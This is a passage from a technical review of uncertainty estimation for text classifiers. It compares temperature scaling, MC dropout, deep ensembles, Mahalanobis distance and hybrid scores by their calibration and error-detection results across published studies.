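The standard cheap remedy for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* made popular. It divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An engineer fits T on labelled validation texts, choosing the value that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood, without changing the network's weights. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For the double-charge message, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a T of 2 lowers the probability of billing from 0.67 to 0.51. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted label does not change.

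With two labels, temperature scaling does not change the ranking of single-pass confidence either. The top probability is sigmoid(|z|/T), where z is the difference between the logits and T is the temperature, and this rises with |z| for any T. Hossain and colleagues used a BERT classifier to judge whether a passage in SQuAD 2.0 contains the answer to a question. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.187 to 0.079 and left its AURC at 0.3186. However, coverage at a confidence threshold of 0.9 fell from 47% to zero, so anyone who rescales the probabilities has to reset the threshold as well.

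With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how texts rank, even by top probability. Take two texts with probabilities (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.55, 0.44, 0.01). The first ranks higher, but at T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.49, and the order reverses. This happens because softening raises both of the first text's weaker alternatives, while the second text still has only one strong alternative. On MNLI, a dataset with three labels for how two sentences relate, the effect in Hossain and colleagues' test was tiny, with AURC going from 0.1446 to 0.1441.

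MC dropout raises a further question, which is whether to apply T before or after combining the passes. Applied to the combined answer, it behaves as above and cannot reorder texts with two labels. Applied to each pass before averaging the probabilities, it can. Suppose one text has a logit difference of 1.5 in both of two passes, and another has 6 in one pass and 0 in the other:

| | 1.5 and 1.5 | 6 and 0 |
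|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability, T = 1 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Averaged probability, T = 2 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

At T = 1, the pass with a difference of 6 is already so close to certainty that the extra size of the difference has little effect. Dividing the difference by 2 brings it back into the range where its size matters, and the second text then ranks above the first. Early scaling can therefore improve or worsen the ranking, so a study that uses it should not attribute the whole change to dropout.

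Hossain and colleagues fit T after combining the passes, but they average the logits rather than the probabilities. If the dropout noise is centred on the single-pass logit, the average equals that logit, and the pull towards 0.5 that comes from averaging probabilities disappears.

### Whether dropout improves calibration

Hossain and colleagues' method, UAT-LITE, uses dropout inside the network as well as at its output. It measures how much each word piece's embedding varies between passes and, in its default form, spreads the attention of the more variable word pieces more evenly over the text. This is meant to make the model rely less on unstable words. But dropout at a fixed rate makes each number in an embedding vary in proportion to its size, so the measured instability largely reflects the average size of those numbers, which may have little to do with what the model has failed to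 learn.

The table shows ECE for BERT-base on three tasks, including SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Single pass, temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 throughout | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.101 |
| MC dropout, UAT-LITE's rates | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.116 |
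| Global MC dropout, 10 passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| UAT-LITE, 10 passes | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| UAT-LITE, temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The fourth row is a control that uses UAT-LITE's dropout rates (0.1 for the embeddings, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for the feed-forward parts) without its change to attention. The control's average ECE was worse than that of a single pass, so the tuned rates alone did not improve calibration. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the change to attention. The fifth row weakens that conclusion, because a version of MC dropout without the change had a lower ECE than UAT-LITE on all three tasks.

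The average reduction is also smaller than the roughly 20% given in the abstract. The averages in the table fall by 10%, and calibration got worse on SST-2. Temperature scaling did far better than any dropout method used without it and added less than a millisecond per batch, while UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as a single pass. The MNLI classifier labeled only about 72% of the pairs correctly, compared with 84.9% for the BERT-base of Xin and colleagues, so a better-trained classifier might respond differently.

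Calibration and abstention also moved in opposite directions on MNLI. Global MC dropout cut ECE from 0.082 to 0.057 but raised AURC from 0.1446 to 0.1478. The rise in AURC is small, and a slight loss of accuracy may explain it, but AURC did not improve despite the large drop in ECE.

Holm and colleagues compared the two approaches on five datasets, with 50 passes and dropout only in the final dropout layer. These are their ECEs for the classifier built on BERT:

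| Dataset | Accuracy, single pass | ECE, single pass | ECE, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 86.4% | 0.0253 | 0.0275 |
| IMDb film reviews | 93.6% | 0.0043 | 0.0061 |
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7% | 0.0097 | 0.0083 |
| Wikipedia, citation needed or not | 92.3% | 0.0279 | 0.0370 |
| SST-2 sentences | 74.4% | 0.0472 | 0.0535 |

The single pass had the lower ECE on every dataset except Amazon, but most of the differences are too small to be strong evidence. On the 872 SST-2 sentences, a perfectly calibrated two-label classifier would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 by chance if its confidences were spread evenly over five bins. Still, the results show no improvement that would justify 50 passes. Averaging probabilities lowers confidence, which improves calibration only where the classifier was already overconfident.

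Holm and colleagues warn that ECE can make an overconfident model look well calibrated if its accuracy is high, and say they expected it to favour the single pass for this reason. Arithmetic supports their warning. A classifier that always has a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate. If it is right on 98% of texts, its ECE is only 0.02, even though it is fully confident in every error and its AUROC is 0.5. At 75% accuracy, its ECE is 0.25.

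Holm and colleagues then lowered the accuracy by adding random noise to the newsgroup posts' embeddings. The single pass's confidence stayed high, while the average confidence of MC dropout remained closer to its accuracy. This suggests that dropout may help calibration more when a classifier is performing badly, but it is only one experiment with artificial noise. They also left out temperature scaling because finding the best temperature takes time, and a fitted temperature might have closed some of the gap between the single pass and MC dropout.

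## Dropout against a single pass on familiar text

Researchers have mostly compared dropout with a single pass on familiar text, meaning test texts from the same source as the training texts. Some found clear gains from dropout, others found none, and a few found it made the ranking worse.

Several of these experiments report the softmax response and the sampled maximum probability rather than entropy. For tasks with two labels, the results also apply to single-pass entropy and predictive entropy.

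### Gains with dropout in every layer

The main evidence for dropout comes from a 2022 study by Vazhentsev and colleagues, who tested ELECTRA-base and DeBERTa, a slightly larger encoder with 138 million parameters. They used the same three two-label tasks as Shelmanov and colleagues: paraphrases (MRPC), sentiment (SST-2) and grammar (CoLA). They kept every dropout layer active at a rate of 0.1 and ran 20 passes per text. They trained each classifier with six random seeds. The table gives the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (lower is better) and its standard deviation between seeds.

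| Network and score | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, softmax response | 22.32 ± 8.08 | 17.93 ± 3.84 | 49.48 ± 3.71 |
| ELECTRA, sampled maximum probability | 14.38 ± 2.07 | 14.00 ± 2.20 | 42.95 ± 5.98 |
| DeBERTa, softmax response | 19.42 ± 3.58 | 17.83 ± 3.89 | 64.05 ± 7.42 |
| DeBERTa, sampled maximum probability | 15.06 ± 3.93 | 13.59 ± 2.30 | 55.17 ± 3.76 |

These areas are sums over the test texts. Dividing them by the number of paraphrase pairs, roughly 400, gives an AURC of about 0.055 for ELECTRA's single pass and 0.035 with dropout.

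The paper's reversed pair proportions (RPP) and ELECTRA's validation accuracies together give a rough AUROC, assuming that averaging the passes left accuracy unchanged. Dropout raises it from 0.78 to 0.85 on paraphrases, from 0.80 to 0.85 on sentiment and from 0.78 to 0.81 on grammar. Shelmanov and colleagues had earlier found gains of 3.2 to 5.5 points. The agreement is reassuring, but the results are not independent because the two papers share several researchers, the encoder and the datasets.

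Results vary widely between seeds. If we treat the two means in each comparison as independent, the gap between them is 2.0 to 2.6 times its standard error in all six cases. One such gap from six seeds would be borderline evidence, but six in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance, even though the two encoders share their test sets. A paired comparison within each seed would have been more precise.

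On paraphrases, dropout also cut ELECTRA's standard deviation across seeds from 8.08 to 2.07. It probably helped most where training had gone badly, so a classifier that trained well should gain less than average.

All three training sets were small. The paraphrase set had 3,700 pairs, and the grammar set had 8,600 sentences. For sentiment, the researchers kept only a tenth of the 67,300 available sentences.

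### Earlier results without a gain

A year earlier, Xin and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the softmax response with the variance of the predicted label's probability over ten passes, using a dropout rate of only 0.01. Each cell below gives the area for the softmax response, then the area for dropout. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the MNLI column covers the half of the test data that matches the training sources.

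| Network | Paraphrase | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 33.8 / 38.3 | 111.9 / 130.1 | 514.8 / 639.0 |
| BERT-large | 27.0 / 35.9 | 105.6 / 114.6 | 486.1 / 482.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 16.0 / 43.9 | 122.8 / 160.0 | 469.3 / 921.1 |

The single pass detected errors better than dropout in every comparison except BERT-large on MNLI, including all three with an LSTM, an older type of network. Both scores applied to the same predicted labels, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the gap. For BERT-base on MNLI, the reported RPPs correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80 for the softmax response and 0.73 for dropout.

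Sampling error probably explains part of the deficit. A variance estimated from ten normally distributed draws has a standard deviation of √(2/9), or 47%, of the true value, so a text's score can easily be 50% too high. If the noise in the logits is similar for all texts, even a perfect estimate of the variance would only rank texts in the same order as a single pass on a two-label task. More passes would then help dropout match the softmax response but not beat it. This fits another of Xin and colleagues' findings, that dropout needed at least 20 passes to become comparable.

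Sampling error explains only part of the difference. Vazhentsev and colleagues also ranked texts by variance, using 20 passes and a dropout rate of 0.1, and on paraphrases got an area of 13.97, against 22.32 for the single pass. Xin and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.1, with BERT-base, and found it worse than 0.01. The two teams used different encoders, and nobody has isolated what else accounts for the difference in their results.

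In 2022, Holm and colleagues tested their BERT-based classifier for 20 newsgroup topics with 50 passes and dropout only in the final dropout layer, at a rate of 0.5. They withheld the most uncertain posts and computed macro-F1 on the rest:

| Score | None withheld | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, single pass | 0.858 | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Vote entropy | 0.859 | 0.905 | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
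| Averaged probabilities | 0.859 | 0.899 | 0.923 | 0.941 | 0.949 |

With 40% withheld, about 2,400 posts remain, so the gap of 0.004 between the single pass and vote entropy amounts to roughly nine posts, which could easily be chance. When the researchers replaced BERT's vectors with older, fixed word vectors, vote entropy led by a similarly trivial margin, 0.942 to 0.940. The two methods are best read as tied, although dropout takes many times the computation.

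The third row of the table is poor evidence about predictive entropy, although averaging scores clearly worse there than the single pass. Holm and colleagues do not state how they reduced the 20 averaged probabilities to one number for ranking. If they had used the highest probability, the result should have been close to the single pass, because dropout in the last layer changes the probabilities so little. The figures instead nearly match those for another score in the paper, the variance of the final layer's outputs in a single pass, which reached 0.948 with 40% withheld. The choice of summary may therefore have caused the worse score. The researchers also caution that dropout throughout the network might do better.

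A biomedical comparison, *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models* (Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, 2024), also limited the randomness to the last layer. The researchers trained classifiers on three English and three French datasets, with ten seeds each. Their random classifiers used DropConnect, a relative of dropout that switches off individual weights instead of whole units, and averaged three passes. They measured error-detection AUROC, which is how often a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one.

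With general-purpose encoders, DropConnect changed the AUROC by between −1.6 and +1.0 points, and by −0.1 on average. With encoders pre-trained on medical text, it raised the AUROC by 1.9 points on average but lowered it on two of the six datasets. The ordinary and DropConnect classifiers were separate networks with different errors, so the gains partly reflect those different errors, not only better ranking. On a dataset of English medical inferences, for instance, the AUROC rose from 73.2% to 77.0% while accuracy rose from 77.2% to 80.0%.

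The reported entropies are also inconsistent with the calibration error. For the ordinary general-purpose classifier on the same inference task, the paper gives an accuracy of 73.8% and an expected calibration error of 0.128. Average confidence must then be at least 0.61, which with three labels limits average entropy to 0.94 nats. The reported average is 1.02, so the entropy and the calibration error cannot have come from the same probabilities. Applying the softmax twice by mistake would produce entropies of about this size, and with three or more labels it could also alter the ranking. The study is best taken as weak evidence that randomness in the last layer makes little difference.

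### Comparisons from 2025

Ficsor and Berend (2025), in *SUE*, went back to using dropout in every layer. Three of their tasks are binary. ParaDetox and Jigsaw cover toxic comments, and a Twitter dataset covers hateful and offensive posts. The table gives excess AURC multiplied by 100, first for single-pass entropy and then for the sampled maximum probability.

| Network | ParaDetox | Twitter | Jigsaw |
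|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.37 / 0.30 | 1.84 / 1.73 | 0.65 / 0.55 |
| BERT-large | 0.45 / 0.33 | 2.18 / 2.24 | 0.67 / 0.55 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.17 / 0.12 | 2.03 / 1.92 | 0.64 / 0.51 |

Dropout did better than a single pass in eight of the nine comparisons. The researchers tried 10, 25 and 50 passes and reported the best result for each dropout score, which slightly favours dropout. On Jigsaw, however, the gaps of 0.10 or more are larger than the standard deviations, which are all below 0.10.

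Dropout's gains are small in absolute terms. The BERT-base classifier labels 93% of the Jigsaw comments correctly, and a random ranking would have an excess AURC of about 6.8 on this scale. A single pass removes 90% of that excess, and dropout removes 92%. Dropout lowers the error rate, averaged over all coverages, by a tenth of a percentage point.

Ficsor and Berend also used Adversarial NLI, a deliberately difficult three-label task. They conclude that dropout becomes less effective on harder tasks. But their classifiers were right only 35% to 40% of the time, barely better than guessing among three labels. At 39% accuracy, a random ranking has an excess AURC of 36.7. In the dataset's first round, BERT-base scored 37.1 with single-pass entropy and 36.7 with dropout. Neither entropy score helped identify errors, so the comparison cannot show which is better.

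The results for BERT-large on five older benchmarks are erratic:

| Task | Single-pass entropy | Sampled maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (CoLA) | 4.17 | 4.51 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 17.04 | 29.59 |
| Answer in sentence (QNLI) | 11.80 | 8.10 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 7.39 | 7.81 |

Dropout's excess AURC of 29.59 on the paraphrase task would be strong evidence against it if the result were typical. But that score is worse than random for any classifier with more than 62% accuracy, and even the single pass is worse than random if accuracy exceeds about 81%. Xin and colleagues' BERT-large reached an F1 of 89% on this dataset. Their total area on QNLI, divided by the number of texts, was about 0.02, while Ficsor and Berend's excess alone is 0.118 for the single pass. Ficsor and Berend's classifiers were evidently much weaker on these tasks,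 or their reduced datasets were much harder. The table also doesn't report the spread between seeds, and one failed training run could account for the paraphrase row.

Vazhentsev and colleagues reported the clearest gain on a large dataset in a 2025 study of medical texts. They used GatorTron, a medical encoder, to predict from hospital notes whether a patient would die, with 260,195 records from 34,692 patients. They kept every dropout layer active and used 20 passes and five seeds. Over the first half of the curve, normalised AURC (higher is better) rose from 0.38 for the softmax response to 0.48 for the sampled maximum probability, with standard deviations of about 0.01. Over the whole curve, it rose from 0.55 to 0.64.

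On nine million outpatient records with 363 possible diagnoses, the gain was smaller, from 0.40 to 0.44. The researchers trained only one network on this dataset because of its size. With so many labels, the sampled maximum probability and predictive entropy can rank records differently, but the researchers reported no figure for predictive entropy with dropout. In the single pass, entropy scored 0.37, which was worse than the top probability.

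On a third task, assigning several diagnostic codes to each hospital document, dropout scored −0.23, which is worse than withholding documents at random. The softmax response scored 0.25. This result is weak evidence about ordinary classification, because when a document can have many labels, the probability of the most likely one does not show whether the whole set is right.

The study's five mental-health datasets cover only 190 to 557 people each. On these datasets, the differences between the softmax response and the sampled maximum probability ranged from −0.10 to +0.07, well within the variation between random seeds.

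In 2026, dropout brought no benefit on familiar text for Hossain and colleagues' BERT on MNLI or on Khallaf and Sharoff's English sentences.

### Why the experiments disagree

The position of the dropout layers explains much of the variation in results. Holm and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues confined the randomness to the last layer and found little or no average gain with general-purpose encoders. Most of the clear gains came from networks with dropout in every layer, as in the direct comparison by Shelmanov and colleagues. But dropout in every layer does not guarantee a clear gain. In their 2022 study, Vazhentsev and colleagues also tagged names in news text with every dropout layer active. Compared with the softmax response, dropout lowered the area only from 6.08 to 6.04 when they scored individual words, but from 18.81 to 15.79 when they scored whole sentences.

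How the passes are combined also matters. On Ficsor and Berend's three toxic and offensive language tasks, mutual information beat the softmax response in only two of nine comparisons and tied in one, although it was computed from the same kind of passes as the winning sampled maximum probability. On the outpatient records, mutual information scored 0.33 and probability variance 0.28, both below the single pass. Both scores largely miss uncertainty that all the passes share, which may be why Xin and colleagues, who used only variance, found so little value in dropout. However, all three dropout scores beat the single pass on Vazhentsev and colleagues' small datasets, so the choice of score cannot explain every difference.

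Training set size alone is a poor predictor of how much dropout improves on a single pass. A shortage of data could explain the 2022 gains, which all came from small training sets, because a network that has seen few examples has more left to learn and its passes are more likely to disagree. But the mortality classifier had a large dataset and still gained 0.10, while the name tagger learned from only about 1,400 sentences and gained almost nothing per word. A proper test would train the same encoder on, say, 2%, 10% and 100% of one dataset and compare the dropout and single-pass scores each time.

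Perhaps dropout looked good in 2022 because the single pass it had to beat was unusually bad. Xin and colleagues had proposed a way to improve the single pass, which they called error regularisation. It adds a penalty during training:

penalty = λ Σ max(0, cᵢ − cⱼ)²

The sum runs over pairs in each training batch where the classifier is wrong on text i and right on text j. Here c is the top probability and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when every error has lower confidence than every correct answer. It acts directly on the ranking and adds no computation when classifying a new text. In Xin and colleagues' tests, it reduced the area for BERT-large from 27.0 to 20.6 on paraphrases and from 486.1 to 417.7 on MNLI, with little change in accuracy.

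Vazhentsev and colleagues applied the same penalty in 2022. In this table, the first number is for the softmax response and the second for the sampled maximum probability.

| Network and training | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, ordinary | 22.32 / 14.38 | 17.93 / 14.00 | 49.48 / 42.95 |
| ELECTRA, with penalty | 14.62 / 12.91 | 14.56 / 12.22 | 56.97 / 46.10 |
| DeBERTa, ordinary | 19.42 / 15.06 | 17.83 / 13.59 | 64.05 / 55.17 |
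| DeBERTa, with penalty | 17.54 / 12.30 | 16.50 / 12.26 | 71.28 / 55.28 |

A weak baseline largely explains the size of the most striking result, ELECTRA's gain from dropout on paraphrases. A single pass of the penalised classifier, with an area of 14.62, does about as well as 20 dropout passes of the ordinary one, at 14.38. Adding dropout to the penalised classifier gains only 1.7 more, which is within the noise. DeBERTa, by contrast, gains 4.4 from dropout on paraphrases without the penalty and 5.2 with it. Dropout has the lower area in all 12 comparisons in the table, so a weak baseline does not explain the general pattern.

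The penalty may have contributed less to the improvement than it appears from the table. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each version, choosing them by accuracy. The ordinary ELECTRA classifiers trained for 12 epochs on the paraphrase data and 15 on the sentiment data, whereas the penalised ones trained for 7 and 5. Longer training tends to make a network more confident, including on its errors, so the shorter schedule could have improved the ranking by itself. On grammar, the two schedules were almost the same length (8 and 7 epochs), the penalty was very weak, and the ranking from a single pass got worse. The standard deviation of that result was 9.69, so the decline may be noise.

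An engineer can check this by training a few versions of the classifier for different lengths of time and comparing their single-pass AURCs on validation texts. Over the life of a busy service, this takes far less compute than running every message through the classifier 20 times.

### Other ways to use the computation

A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their probabilities. Its members can differ more than dropout passes do, because each has its own weights. The Mahalanobis distance uses one network and one pass. It measures how far a text lies from the training texts inside the network:

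1. Run the training texts through the network and store the vector that each one produces just before the output layer.
2. Compute the mean vector μ of each label and one covariance matrix Σ for all the labels.
3. For a new text with vector h, compute (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) for every label and take the smallest value as the uncertainty.

Dividing by the covariance makes distance count for more in directions where the training vectors vary little. The score is high for a text that resembles none of the training texts, and it can also be high for an ambiguous text that falls between two well-separated groups.

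Vazhentsev and colleagues compared both methods with dropout in 2022. They also tried the distance on networks trained with spectral normalisation, which limits how much the output layer can stretch or squeeze distances by dividing its weights by their largest singular value. These are the areas for ELECTRA:

| Method | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Grammar | Passes per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 22.32 | 17.93 | 49.48 | 1 |
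| MC dropout | 14.38 | 14.00 | 42.95 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble | 13.01 | 12.13 | 43.73 | 5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.69 | 13.08 | 41.73 | 1 |
| The same, with spectral normalisation | 13.44 | 11.77 | 40.07 | 1 |

The ensemble consisted of five networks, each trained on a random 90% of the data. It matched or slightly beat dropout with a quarter of the passes, but it needs five training runs and five stored copies of the network. Its lead was much larger on tagging names, with an area of 4.16 per word against 6.04 for dropout. For a service that classifies millions of texts, five training runs may well take less computation than 15 extra passes on every text.

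In the 2022 results, the distance did as well as dropout while needing only a single pass. The version with spectral normalisation had an advantage, because the researchers tuned its settings on validation texts to minimise the same area used in the comparison, while dropout kept a fixed rate and number of passes. The distance's good results did not carry over reliably to other datasets in 2025. On Jigsaw, Ficsor and Berend's BERT-base had an excess AURC of 5.91 with the distance, close to the 6.8 expected from a random ranking, against 0.65 for single-pass entropy. On the outpatient records, the distance scored −0.06, slightly worse than random. On mortality it reached 0.37, no better than the softmax response.

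Combining the distance with the softmax response is safer. In their medical study, Vazhentsev and colleagues rank each text by distance and by top probability, then merge the two ranks with weights fitted on validation texts. The best of these hybrids, which need only one pass per text, reached 0.47 on mortality, against 0.48 for the sampled maximum probability, and 0.47 on the outpatient records, against 0.44. A different hybrid was best on each dataset, so a user would also have to choose among them on validation texts.

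Ficsor and Berend's own method, SUE, represents each text's vector as a sum of a few recurring patterns and counts how often each pattern occurs in texts the classifier got right and in texts it got wrong. A new text gets a high uncertainty score if its patterns are more common among the errors. For BERT-base, SUE beat dropout on Jigsaw (0.40 against 0.55) but lost on ParaDetox (0.46 against 0.30) and Twitter (1.95 against 1.73). On the first round of Adversarial NLI, where single-pass entropy and dropout were no better than random, SUE reached 29.6. Outside the five older benchmarks, SUE used 8,000 labelled texts that the classifier had not been trained on. That is more than the entire paraphrase training set on which dropout had its largest gain.

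## Errors on which the passes agree

On some errors, every dropout pass gives the same wrong label a high probability. These errors have low entropy, so a system that abstains only when entropy is high will still output the wrong label.

### A shortcut that survives every mask

Dropout passes have different masks but share one set of trained weights. If the classifier has learned a misleading rule from its training data, every pass applies it. Suppose nearly all the training messages containing the word "cancel" had the label cancellation. Relying on that word would lower the training loss, even though it fails on a few messages. Now a customer writes, "Please don't cancel my plan, just refund the second charge." A person would file this under billing, but five passes might give these probabilities:

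| Pass | Billing | Technical fault | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.948 |

The predictive entropy for the misclassified message is 0.23 nats, about a fifth of the three-label maximum, and the mutual information is only 0.003. The earlier message about the double charge was labeled correctly but had a predictive entropy of 0.85. A system that withheld whichever of the two predictions had the higher entropy would therefore withhold the correct one.

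Dropout training may even make a shortcut more resistant to dropout. Miok and colleagues note that it distributes information across the network, which makes the network robust to missing units. Suppose the word "cancel" gives the cancellation class a lead of 3 in the logits, through 100 units that contribute equally. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation of that lead across masks is 3/(3 × √100) = 0.1, so practically no mask can reverse it. If the whole lead came through a single unit, one mask in ten would erase it. Dropout in earlier layers adds more variation, but it typically zeroes a tenth of the numbers that represent the word rather than removing the whole word.

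Some evidence suggests that hate-speech classifiers rely on keywords as shortcuts. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) compared two BERT classifiers on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three people. The first was fine-tuned on the majority label. The second was fine-tuned to predict each annotator's label separately, and the majority of its predictions became its answer. The classifiers disagreed on 1,945 posts. In 58% of these, the first wrongly labelled the post hateful and the second was correct, and most of those posts contained slurs or the names of social groups. The comparison does not establish that dropout passes would have agreed on these errors.

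### When wrong answers have lower entropy

If a classifier makes enough confident errors, its wrong answers can have lower entropy on average than its right ones. Abstaining on high-entropy inputs then lowers accuracy on the rest. The clearest example is from audio rather than text. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 20 dropout passes of a cough detector on 12,161 recordings. Mean predictive entropy was 0.451 on wrong answers and 0.571 on right ones. Accuracy was 78.2% on all the recordings but 60.4% on the half with the lowest entropy.

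Most of the detector's errors were false alarms. One listener reviewed 186 of them and found that 61% involved speech, such as people counting or reciting letters. The reported precision and recall imply about 2,190 false alarms and 465 missed coughs on the whole test set. The low-entropy half contained about 2,410 errors, so at least 1,940 of those must have been false alarms.

The detector's decision rule probably contributed to the reversal. The detector reports a cough only when the probability exceeds 0.7, but entropy peaks at 0.5. A reported cough can therefore have an entropy of at most 0.61, while a correctly dismissed sound can have up to 0.693. Solkhan and colleagues later applied temperature scaling and moved the threshold to the equivalent of about 0.8 on the original scale. Abstaining on low-confidence answers then raised accuracy by more than 11 points at half coverage. With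 two labels, temperature scaling cannot reorder the single-pass answers, so the new threshold may explain part of that gain.

The 2025 medical study by Vazhentsev and colleagues found a similar reversal in text, on a dataset for detecting anxiety from written descriptions. On their normalised scale, where random abstention scores 0, the softmax response scored −0.29 and the maximum probability sampled over 20 passes scored −0.28, so the passes did not correct the ranking. With two labels, predictive entropy ranks the texts in the same order as the sampled maximum probability and so gets the same score. The standard deviations of the two scores were 0.15 and 0.19, so chance may have played a part in the reversal.

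### Correct answers with high entropy

Entropy also flags many correct answers. Suppose 100 reviews are so mixed that the averaged probability of the predicted label is 0.55 for each. If the classifier is well calibrated, it labels about 55 correctly. Withholding all 100 answers avoids about 45 errors but also withholds about 55 correct answers. If careful readers would be just as divided, no uncertainty score could reliably identify the errors.

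When Khallaf and Sharoff withheld the 10% of sentences with the highest predictive entropy, 34% of the withheld English sentences and 50% of the Russian ones were misclassified. The entropy signal is still useful for English, since only about 11% of all the English sentences were misclassified. Single-pass entropy did slightly better on English, at 37%.

### When the reference label is wrong or disputed

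All these figures assume that the reference labels are right. Even a little label noise can make a good score look mediocre. Suppose a two-label classifier is truly wrong on 500 of 10,000 texts, and its entropy separates those errors with an AUROC of 0.90. Now suppose 3% of the reference labels are wrong, at random:

- 285 correct answers now count as errors, with entropies typical of correct answers.
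- 15 real errors now count as correct.
- Of the 770 apparent errors, 485 are real.

The measured AUROC is about (485 × 0.90 + 285 × 0.50)/770 = 0.75. The classifier and its entropies have not changed, but 37% of its apparent errors are now labeling mistakes. If the wrong labels fell mainly on ambiguous texts, the measured AUROC would drop less and could rise.

Some labels are debatable but not plainly wrong. Suppose 60% of readers would call a post hateful. A majority of three randomly chosen readers would still label it "not hateful" 35% of the time. A classifier that always agreed with most readers would therefore be scored as wrong on about a third of such posts.

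Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) give an example from a toxicity dataset in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*. One user calls another a moron, and the classifier labels the comment toxic, but the reference label is neutral. The comment had a higher softmax uncertainty than 93% of the test texts, which the researchers count as a correct warning of an error. Many readers would say the classifier was right and the label wrong. The researchers caution that mislabelled texts, or texts whose labels reflect stereotypes, can also have low uncertainty.

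Classifiers tend to be less confident on disputed texts. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found that confidence fell as annotators disagreed more. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, the softmax response and the variance across dropout passes correlated moderately with annotator disagreement and highly with each other. That paper's classifier predicted each annotator's label separately, and disagreement among those predictions was a better guide to annotator disagreement. Training such a classifier requires each annotator's labels, but many datasets keep only the majority label.

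*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compared 23 emotion categories, using a method other than dropout to sample the network's weights. Categories with more data uncertainty tended to have more annotator disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.49 on validation texts and 0.34 on test texts. Because there were so few categories, the 95% interval for the validation correlation is wide, from 0.10 to 0.78. The result also concerns whole categories, so it does not establish that data uncertainty can identify individual texts on which annotators disagree.

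### More training data, sometimes worse warnings

More training examples might be expected to remove confident errors, but the evidence is mixed. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, tested eight kinds of model, including an LSTM and a BERT with MC dropout. They used three tasks and three training sizes for each:

| Language | Task | Training examples |
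|---|---|---|
| English | Sorting voice commands by intent | 10,000, 12,500 or 15,000 |
| Danish | Tagging names in news | 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 |
| Finnish | Tagging parts of speech | 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 |

One study measured Kendall's τ between a model's uncertainty and its loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability. A τ near 1 means the model is most uncertain where it does worst. On English commands, τ was 0.57 for BERT with dropout and 0.87 for a single-pass BERT. However, the dropout version labelled only 45% of the commands correctly, against 79% for the single-pass one, so poor training may explain the gap.

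More training data improved the pre-trained models' task performance but could weaken the correlation between uncertainty and loss on text from a new source. On Danish tweets, the models trained on the fewest news sentences had the highest correlations. Ulmer and colleagues speculate that longer fine-tuning makes a network lose features that would have raised its uncertainty. If so, more data could turn some uncertain errors into confident ones. The plotted example used a BERT without dropout to tag individual words, so it is only indirect evidence about dropout entropy for whole texts.

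The study also compared total uncertainty with its parts for each word in a few sentences. Mutual information was low in the models that made several predictions, so most of their predictive entropy came from expected entropy. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that total uncertainty largely follows data uncertainty. This observation is qualitative, and the dropout models may have had low mutual information because they had too little dropout noise, which keeps it low whatever the text.

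### Adding distance to probability

A text can be unlike the training texts even when every pass is confident about it. The 2023 hybrid method therefore combines the Mahalanobis distance with the softmax response, both from a single pass:

1. Compute both uncertainty scores and replace each with its rank in a reference set of texts, since their raw values are on different scales.
2. If the distance is below a threshold, treat the text as familiar and use only its probability rank. An ambiguous text keeps its rank among all the reference texts. A clearer one is ranked among the familiar texts only, which gives it a lower number.
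3. If the distance is above the threshold, compute (1 − α) × distance rank + α × probability rank.

Labelled validation texts determine α and the thresholds. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with five training runs each. These are some of the areas under the risk–coverage curve for ELECTRA, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Softmax response | Distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
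| Toxic comments (ParaDetox) | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 887.1 | 912.9 | 878.3 |
| Implicit hate | 380.2 | 386.1 | 386.0 |
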